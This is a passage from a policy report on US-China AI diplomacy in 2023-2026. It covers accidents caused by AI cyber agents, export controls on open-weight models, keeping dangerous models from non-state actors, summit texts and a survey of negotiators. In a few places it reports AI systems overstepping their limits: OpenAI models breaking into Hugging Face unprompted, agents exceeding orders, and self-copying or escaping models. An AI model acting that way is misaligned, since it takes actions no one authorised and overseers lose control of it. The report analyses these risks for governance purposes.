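Accidents are different because nobody wants them. WannaCry's victims included countries its makers had little reason to attack, and NotPetya damaged Russia's own oil company. AI agents could make such accidents more common by working faster than people can supervise. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, and a military agent could also exceed its orders.

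Suppose a cyber force carries out 50 operations a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of accidentally shutting down a hospital or a nuclear warning system. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 10%. If AI lets the same force carry out 1,000 operations, the chance rises to 86%. If a rule made operators programme their agents to avoid these networks, and this cut the risk of each operation to 0.05%, the chance would fall to 39%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule could become more useful as AI increases the number of operations, even if it never prevented a deliberate attack.

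Each government could adopt such a rule for its own agents without waiting for the other. An agreement would also give them a way to explain accidents. If a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital by mistake, Beijing could point to the rule, admit the error and help repair the damage. Washington would have some reason to believe Beijing if Chinese hackers had generally left hospitals alone, and much less if they had not.

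The deal could do harm if it made anyone careless, for instance if a hospital spent less on backups because two presidents had promised not to attack it. But criminals would still try to break in every day, so few hospitals could safely relax their defences.

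## Would it be easier to agree on keeping dangerous models from non-state actors?

Rivals could also divide AI risks by who misuses a model instead of by type of harm. The United States and China would keep whatever AI they wanted for their own militaries and intelligence agencies, but work together to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals.

A general ban on AI cyber weapons would require governments to give up too much. A rule that covered only criminals would be more appealing because neither government would have to give up a weapon. V would shrink to each government's burden of policing its own companies and citizens. D would shrink too, because neither would have to admit inspectors to its cyber units.

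The rule would leave a lot of danger in place. It would not prevent a state attack like NotPetya or stop a government laboratory from losing control of an AI system. The abilities that states kept could also leak, as the NSA's hacking tools did before WannaCry.

### How the nuclear precedents worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known bargain of this kind. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, while every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, the others got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament in good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

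The treaty has a fairly good record. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. Alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many countries, so the low number isn't due to the treaty alone.

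The treaty's promises are about states, not terrorists. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that it still made nuclear terrorism harder by leading to strict controls on nuclear materials and making governments responsible for policing their own companies and institutions.

Those controls did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, from running a network that sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In April 2004, soon after the network came to light, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also secure dangerous materials and control their export, even if they never joined the relevant treaties.

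Almost every government has sent the UN at least one report on how it carries out the resolution. But governments write these reports themselves, many national laws still have gaps, and the resolution sets no penalty for falling short. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, though this may be mainly because building one is so difficult. Islamic State did make mustard gas and used it in Syria in 2015. The group controlled territory at the time, so Syrian and Iraqi laws could do little to stop it.

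The comparison with AI is weakest on materials. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are expensive to make, and guards can weigh and count them. A thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, and the larger Qwen model in Palisade's replication tests would fit on a cheap portable drive. Zheng accepts that governments can't apply nuclear controls directly to AI. He wants them to concentrate on the most catastrophic uses instead of trying to deny access to the technology in general.

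### The Brookings proposals and the May 2026 talks

Brookings published its collection earlier in 2026, with essays by American and Chinese members of its Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency channels in case a terrorist disguises an attack as the work of one of the two governments.

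Common guidelines would prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist picks whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. There is some evidence that this could happen. Tech Policy Press cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

Sharing information about suspects would be harder, because the two governments disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020, the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still treats it as a terrorist organisation. An American company that passed on a user's name and questions might help Beijing find a dissident. It would be safer to start by exchanging descriptions of how people misuse models, without naming anyone.

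In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the planned government talks in similar terms, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the dialogue and said it would help AI contribute to human progress, but did not explain how it would work. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* points out that China's official announcement also gave no details of the dialogue's scope.

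Quartz (2026) reported that the agenda was still open in July, when China wanted technical rather than political talks. By November, Bessent was describing a broader dialogue about testing models before release and communicating about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

China's silence in May probably didn't mean that it rejected the idea. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, had already published a report on the subject, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). In October, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce justified new export controls partly by warning that non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code to attack critical infrastructure.

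But Beijing had reason to be wary of Bessent's version. In the same interview, he called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's leading companies release their models to everyone, so a promise to keep powerful models from non-state actors could weaken the main way they compete.

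### Open-weight models

The main obstacle is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, terrorists can download them like anyone else, and the developer can't take them back. A government can therefore keep an open-weight model from non-state actors only by acting before its release.

Chinese developers have strong reasons to release their models' weights, since each new user can improve the models or attract more users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories release their weights and that other developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's AI use in February 2026, measured in tokens, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

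Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve many users online while also training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for them. American chip controls therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights, a practice that worries American security officials.

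Official American policy favours open weights too. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 credited them with "geostrategic value", and MacCarthy and Schonander reported a year later that the US government placed no restrictions on American open models. They warned that pressing China to restrict its open models would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

Some American officials want to restrict Chinese models. According to sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked earlier efforts, but support for a ban was growing again by July. Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). However, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight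 Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had imposed neither a general ban nor a trade blacklisting. Even a ban on American companies using these models would not stop a terrorist abroad from downloading one.

China has gone further in writing rules, but they do little to stop open releases. On October 16, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement from the commerce ministry, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies must already register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad or license them to foreign users. The public could comment on the draft until November 15. The rules would treat a model differently depending on how it reached foreign users:

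| How a model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft Chinese rules | Could the developer cut off a terrorist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online service or app | No export licence needed | Yes |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence if the technology is restricted | No |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | No |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed if the technology is restricted | Only if the developer keeps some control |

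The commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open source and aims to approve open-weight exports almost as soon as companies report them. A government mainly trying to stop terrorists would have put its strictest controls on new open-weight releases. The draft would also prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code by itself, and restrict AI that helps people find software flaws. It is unclear how officials would classify a general model that could do both.

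DeepSeek and MiniMax completed China's new registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster told companies to carry on "as usual". The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now. This matters for an agreement because a government that already registers releases could refuse a dangerous one.

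### A dangerous model one week before release

Suppose a Chinese start-up plans to publish a new model in a week. Its final tests show that the model can find and exploit software flaws about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

The company would first have to tell the Chinese government, which would have to check the result and suspend the automatic licence. Instead of banning the model, Beijing could let the company offer it online, where staff could watch for misuse, or publish a weaker version. It could also delay the release while software developers used the model to find and repair flaws. The delay would protect both countries only if China reported flaws in American software that its own spies might want to exploit.

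If the model had crossed a biological threshold instead, a delay would help much less. Engineers can repair a web browser in days, but it could take years to develop vaccines against the diseases a model might help someone create. The developer would probably have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, if it could, or keep the weights private indefinitely.

Washington would have to accept the same rule for American developers, so it would need legal power to stop them from publishing weights. It used export controls to restrict Claude Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but those were closed models that Anthropic could switch off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls work only at certain chokepoints. An order not to publish weights would have to come before release, and a company might challenge it in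 court as a restriction on speech.

Each government could test a released model to find out whether the other had broken the rule. But by then thousands of people might have copies, and punishing the violator would not get those copies back. Before the release, only the developer and its own government would have the model, so the rival government would have to trust their tests.

The Chinese start-up would lose users and perhaps investors, especially if it had too few chips to offer the model online. American companies that sell closed models would gain customers. Researchers and small businesses in both countries would lose a cheap tool that some of them would have used to protect their own computers.

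Some invented numbers illustrate how the losses from a deal could block it. If publishing the weights would raise each country's annual risk of a 5,000-unit disaster by 0.4 percentage points, holding them back for a year would be worth 20 units to each country. China would lose 12 units of business and influence, and the United States would lose 2. These figures exclude inspection and cheating.

| What happens elsewhere | Benefit to each country | China's net result | US net result |
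| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody publishes a similar model that year | 20 | +8 | +18 |
| A third country's developer publishes one after six months | 10 | −2 | +8 |

In the second case, China would refuse unless it got something in return. Washington could offer enough chips for the start-up to serve its users online, which would keep the weights private and reduce China's loss. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of trade because they want safety talks kept separate from bargaining over chips. The alternative is to bring the third country into the agreement, which would give China 8 units without any compensation.

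Webster reports that many people in Silicon Valley think the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. Beijing may therefore prefer to wait, expecting the Americans to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to block a release. But the leading American models are mostly closed, and their developers can cut off people who misuse them, so six months without incident for a closed model would be weak evidence that an open one was safe.

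Webster also doubts that a better model alone would make Beijing act, since an attacker needs skill and computing power too. He thinks a serious incident might change officials' minds, because they could fear that the world would blame China for a disaster involving a Chinese model, as many people blamed it for COVID-19.

### Hackers who work with governments

An agreement about non-state actors has to define them. Resolution 1540 uses the term for people and groups "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition is clear enough for a uranium smuggler, but less clear for the many hackers who work partly for a government and partly for themselves.

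In 2017, the United States charged two Russian intelligence officers with directing criminals who broke into Yahoo. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. According to the indictment, the officers used him instead of arresting him, and he also searched Yahoo accounts for gift card and credit card numbers to enrich himself.

China's hacking contractors create a similar problem. In 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company. The prosecutors said the company sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it had stolen. It allegedly charged Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The United States also uses private hackers.

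Each government could call its own hackers lawful agents and its rival's hackers criminals. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that companies, researchers and open-source tools connect state and non-state activity.

A stricter definition could help by treating hackers as non-state actors unless a government publicly accepted responsibility for them. If Washington gave Beijing good evidence against a group, Beijing would have to stop the group or admit that it worked for China. Governments use proxies largely to avoid such admissions, so they might reject the definition or dispute any evidence. The problem is smaller in biology, where governments have much less reason to let criminals work with dangerous viruses.

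### Would the deal protect the leaders?

Other countries could object that the United States and China were using safety as an excuse to keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in *China-US launch AI dialogue* that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. She also warns against using security to justify restrictions on open-source models in general.

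The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused the same resentment for decades. Many countries think the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The resentment could be greater over AI, because a country can prosper without nuclear weapons but might fall behind economically without good AI models. The leading AI countries could offer access online, as the nuclear powers offered help with peaceful nuclear technology. But a foreign hospital that relied on Claude Fable in June 2026 would have lost access without any say in the decision, so it has good reason to prefer a model whose weights it can keep.

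Developing countries also have an interest in the rule, since many have weak defences against criminals who use AI. Qi thinks limits should therefore target specific dangerous uses and come with help for countries that lack the means to protect themselves. A rule that covered only models above a biological or cyber threshold would not restrict most open models. For cyber models, it could also set a date for publishing the weights, so that the delay did not give the leaders a permanent advantage.

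Other countries would have more reason to accept the threshold if they helped to choose it. Without their cooperation, a developer in Europe or India could publish a similar model, and the American and Chinese restrictions might delay non-state actors' access by only a few months.

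## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

If the United States and China want other countries to accept a threshold for dangerous models, they will first have to agree on one themselves. So far they have mostly agreed to talk. These are the main official steps since 2023:

| When and where | What it covers | Did both sides publish the same words? | What it obliges them to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
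| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models, including cyber, biological and control risks | Yes, with many other countries | Nothing specific |
| May 2024, Geneva | AI risks, with a focus on military uses | No | Nothing |
| November 2024, Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Very nearly | Keep humans in control of that decision |
| May 2026, Beijing | A future dialogue on AI | No, the American summary left it out | Hold talks |
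| September 2026, Washington | "Risks and benefits" of AI, and AI incidents | Nearly, apart from the name of the technology | Meet in November and set up a channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Guardrails, human control and military decisions | No | Nothing in writing |

None of these steps is a treaty, and none lets either government inspect the other.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The oldest and broadest text is a declaration on the most capable AI models, endorsed in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United States and China both signed it, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of human control, but did not mention AI that copies itself. They promised only to study the risks together and develop their own policies, so no government had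 to change its laws to sign.

The two countries split at later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, endorsed a statement that listed autonomous replication and AI helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons as risks. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI and the United States refused. Politics probably explains these refusals at least as well as disagreement about the dangers does, since China's own safety framework lists loss of control and the spread of weapons knowledge as risks.

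The two governments also decided in November 2023 to hold direct talks, and they first met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes of that meeting as modest. The delegations were badly matched, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as another way to stabilise the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. After the meeting, Washington reported that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing reported that it had objected to American restrictions.

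In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published this in almost the same words. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September 2026 summit, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

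### The Beijing and Washington summits

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit in May covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that two days after the fact sheet was published, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Bessent had described the plan in an interview, including the aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

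The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Paul Triolo had expected the two sides to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent led the American side in both, discussing AI safety and negotiating tariffs in the same week.

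After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
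| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

The two governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a name. The difference may never matter, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But many researchers reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved did not meet that narrower definition.

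A bigger gap is that neither text defines an incident. The term could cover an AI agent escaping from a laboratory, the theft of a model, or a criminal getting AI help with a virus. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government could probably meet its obligations by attending one meeting and supplying a contact.

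A related promise on Beijing's list could prove just as useful. The two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. The AI passage also lacks detail, which may be partly due to a lack of time. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that both countries planned to take up specific problems in November (Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

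### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Officials have since described three different results, and no published text combines them.

Trump spoke of guardrails but named no capability that they would restrict. He said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he did not define the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports, so he may have had very light guardrails in mind.

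In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was Xi's own appeal. Elsewhere in the account, Chinese officials recorded that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but they did not use those words about AI.

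Bessent gave the third account on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". His account is the most specific, but it is inconsistent, because he first said that humans should take part in "any" military decision and then spoke only of major operations. Under the narrower rule, an army could still let drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

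Even the broader rule might change little, because the Pentagon already requires human judgment over the use of force and China called for human control of weapons in a 2021 position paper. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in that sense he was probably right. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

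### The November session

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026)). On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as planned for that month (Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)).

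Neither government had publicly confirmed a separate session by early December. Officials may have met quietly. They could also count the presidents' conversation as a session, because Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

The plans are better documented. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian suggested using the talks to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then to settle which incidents governments should report, how quickly, and what should happen if they don't. It also wanted more countries to have a say.

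Both lists include measures that would help with loss of control, and Yuyuan Tantian mentions models that escape. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China had recommended a similar set of narrow topics after the May summit, including exchanges on testing, talks about terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. So there was some agreement on what to discuss. Abiri wants the governments to go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring them much closer to a rule.

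Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why nuclear weapons came first

Biden and Xi's nuclear statement is hard to explain if rivals can cooperate only on matters outside their competition. Few things matter more in a rivalry between great powers than the command of nuclear weapons, so we would expect them to have started with something less central, such as hospital computers.

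The simplest explanation is that both governments already meant to keep humans in charge. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China had made no equally clear public promise, but the Communist Party insists on strict control of its armed forces, and a leader who let a machine order a nuclear strike would give up his most important decision. Even the Soviet Union, which built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead, left the final step to a small crew in a bunker.

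In the inequality used to judge agreements, V was therefore close to zero. D was zero because neither side admitted inspectors, and C was small because neither government relied on the promise enough to weaken its defences. Almost any benefit would therefore have made signing worthwhile. Suppose the statement cut the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war by one in a million, and such a war would do each country a million units of harm. B would be only 1 unit, but both countries would still gain by signing.

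The history of other nuclear talks supports this explanation. In July 2024, China suspended official nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Limits on warheads would have required China to stop building up its much smaller arsenal. The sentence about nuclear weapons that China accepted four months later did not restrict this build-up.

The statement also leaves room for AI elsewhere in the nuclear system, such as analysing signs of an attack. An essay from Tsinghua CISS argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that both sides should consider AI's possible benefits, so they need to identify red lines they can both accept. Such red lines would be harder to agree on than the statement was. For example, a human with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but may have little time to question it.

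If China gave up nothing by making the promise, however, it is odd that Beijing took so long to make it. An American official publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment in May 2024. That September, China declined to endorse an international blueprint on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons, perhaps because the blueprint also covered many other subjects. Beijing may also have seen that Washington wanted the promise and waited for a good moment to give it, since a promise can be useful in diplomacy even if it requires no military concession.

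The statement could also become harder to honor. If faster missiles left leaders less time to decide, generals might start to want an automatic response. Each country would then have to make a real sacrifice to honor the statement, and neither could check whether the other was doing the same.

### Do the four dangers have an equivalent?

The nuclear promise had two advantages. Neither leader wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and each could honor the promise by making that decision himself. No promise about any of the four AI dangers would clearly have both advantages.

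No government wants to lose control of AI, but deciding to keep control is not enough. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI never decided to let them. Either country could sign Xi's sentence about human control and give up almost nothing, because the sentence doesn't require the delays, tests and monitoring that might keep a system contained. For the same reason, signing it would prevent very little.

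Self-copying AI poses much the same problem, since unauthorised copying is by definition something nobody in charge approved. But a sentence against it would at least name a specific act, unlike a sentence about human control in general. Governments would give up little by promising that their own agencies would not let AI copy itself without approval, as long as spy agencies could still approve copies.

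The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons, so they could readily promise not to use AI to make them. But that promise would not address the main risk, which is that terrorists could use AI to make these weapons.

Cyber offence has the opposite problem, because presidents can order their own hackers to stop but don't want to. The 2015 pledge on commercial theft also showed that it isn't enough for one side to give up nothing if the other has to change its behaviour.

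| Danger | A sentence both governments could probably accept now | What it would leave undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Humans must always be able to shut down an AI system | Testing and slowing down development |
| Autonomous replication | No AI may copy itself without its operator's approval | Copies released by spies and criminals |
| Biological uplift | Neither country will use AI to make biological weapons | Stopping private groups |
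| Cyber offence | A human must approve any attack on nuclear command systems | Almost all hacking |

A statement that commits countries to little may still lead to a more demanding agreement. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later, they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which included inspections. But leaders can also make the same statement while arms control is failing. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated it in Shenzhen in November 2026, nine months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired.

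That declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI or human control over nuclear weapons. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) is scathing about how little the three men agreed on. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). By leaving out human control, the three presidents missed an easy chance to extend the 2024 sentence to Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other country, though the omission doesn't show that Russia rejected it.

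### What the texts leave out

None of the four dangers appears by name in the nuclear statement or in the two lists from September 2026. The Bletchley Declaration includes all of them except autonomous replication.

This is weak evidence about what the governments would accept. The American summary of the May summit also left out AI, even though the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on it. Officials may have discussed more than they published, and the Chinese side blamed the lack of detail in September on too little time. A government might leave out a danger because everyone already agrees about it, or because an argument over one phrase could hold up the rest.

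American and Chinese negotiators have argued about hacking since at least 2013 and wrote a detailed sentence about it in 2015, so they would know how to draft a similar one about AI cyber offence. They have probably left it out because neither side wants to give up much. Self-copying AI is a much newer subject for diplomats, and they may have left it out only because nobody has proposed wording to them.

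Because of these omissions, neither government can accuse the other of breaking a commitment in those areas. If a Chinese model copied itself onto American computers tomorrow, Washington could complain and try the new channel, but it could not cite any rule on self-copying AI that Beijing had accepted.

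## How do diplomats, safety experts and official documents rank the risks?

The official texts contain little about the four dangers, so they are a poor guide to what the United States and China might take up next. Better evidence comes from people who know the talks and from documents in which each country describes its worries about AI.

### A survey of negotiators and safety experts

Shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, published a survey of thirteen people. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues about it. Everyone rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that the talks would make meaningful progress) and value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious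 risks from advanced AI).

Four topics led when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks about nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three risks ranked highly because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. The three risks also overlap, since a terrorist who uses a model to make a virus fits all of them. Biology might have filled fewer of the top places if the survey had treated it as one topic.

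Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave cooperation a better than even chance of working on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The safety experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

The officials' experience probably explains much of their pessimism. China suspended several dialogues in 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect him. Neither failure had anything to do with the merits of the topic, and talks about viruses or software could fail the same way.

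Track II researchers and the professionals who brief Congress on AI also work largely apart, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The researchers may therefore know more about what Chinese experts think, and the officials more about what governments do with such advice. Neither group is neutral. The researchers presumably believe in the unofficial dialogues they give their time to, and officials who have spent years in fruitless negotiations could become pessimistic.

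The survey is too small to settle the order of the topics. Kimmel recruited both groups through professional connections, and some of the safety experts through referrals. The officials were all American, so the survey can't show how Chinese officials would have answered. With seven people, one answer can move a topic's average from just above the middle of the scale to just below it. If their ratings add up to 22, the average is 3.14, and changing one 4 to a 2 lowers it to 2.86.

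A combined ranking also depends on how we combine the scores. Suppose one topic gets 5 for value and 2 for feasibility, and another gets 3.5 for both. They tie if we add the scores, but the second ranks higher, 12.25 to 10, if we multiply them. This matters most for a danger like loss of control, which someone might consider extremely serious but very hard to negotiate about. Loss of control isn't among Kimmel's four leading topics.

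The officials already knew that Biden and Xi had reached an understanding on nuclear risk, so their high rating for it is also less of a forecast than it seems. Their support for repairing software is more informative because the two governments have reached no similar understanding on that.

Chinese sources offer a partial check on this American sample. Tsinghua CISS's examples of AI risks that cross borders include hacking, biological research, autonomous military systems and large-scale disinformation. Teng, an expert interviewed by China Daily (2026), would limit cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors and threats to critical infrastructure. Together, these lists support Kimmel's results on non-state actors and biology. The Tsinghua list also includes disinformation, which would bring back the dispute over what counts as harmful content.

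### What the documents have in common

Official documents cover many more people than a survey of thirteen, but they are less frank. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a study by Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. Kimmel took some of the survey's topics from that study.

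Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents on several subjects, including worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. Both sets of documents also supported using AI to improve safety and involving many different groups in AI governance.

The overlap was weaker on the dangers that matter most for this report. American companies defined "dangerous capabilities" and tested their models for them, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes what such tests generally cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts biological and similar weapons, advanced hacking and advanced autonomous behaviour as areas of consensus. Self-replication would fall under advanced autonomous behaviour.

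A risk can feature strongly in both countries' documents and still be a poor subject for an agreement. Both governments want reliable AI, for example, but each can make its own hospitals' software more reliable without its rival's help. Biological weapons may get less space in the documents yet give the two countries more reason to work together, because one country's precautions also protect the other.

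The comparison is also out of date, since its documents come from 2024 or earlier. China's September 2025 framework paid much more attention to weapons. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that look up information, and it told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training.

A newer comparison, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, finds more agreement. It argues that American, Chinese, European and Emirati frameworks share the basic idea that someone should test models for a few extreme dangers before release. It cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose framework, written with the safety organisation Concordia AI, requires such tests. This is a real change from what Siddiqui and colleagues found, but one laboratory's rules don't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba would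 do.

### How Chinese institutions rank loss of control

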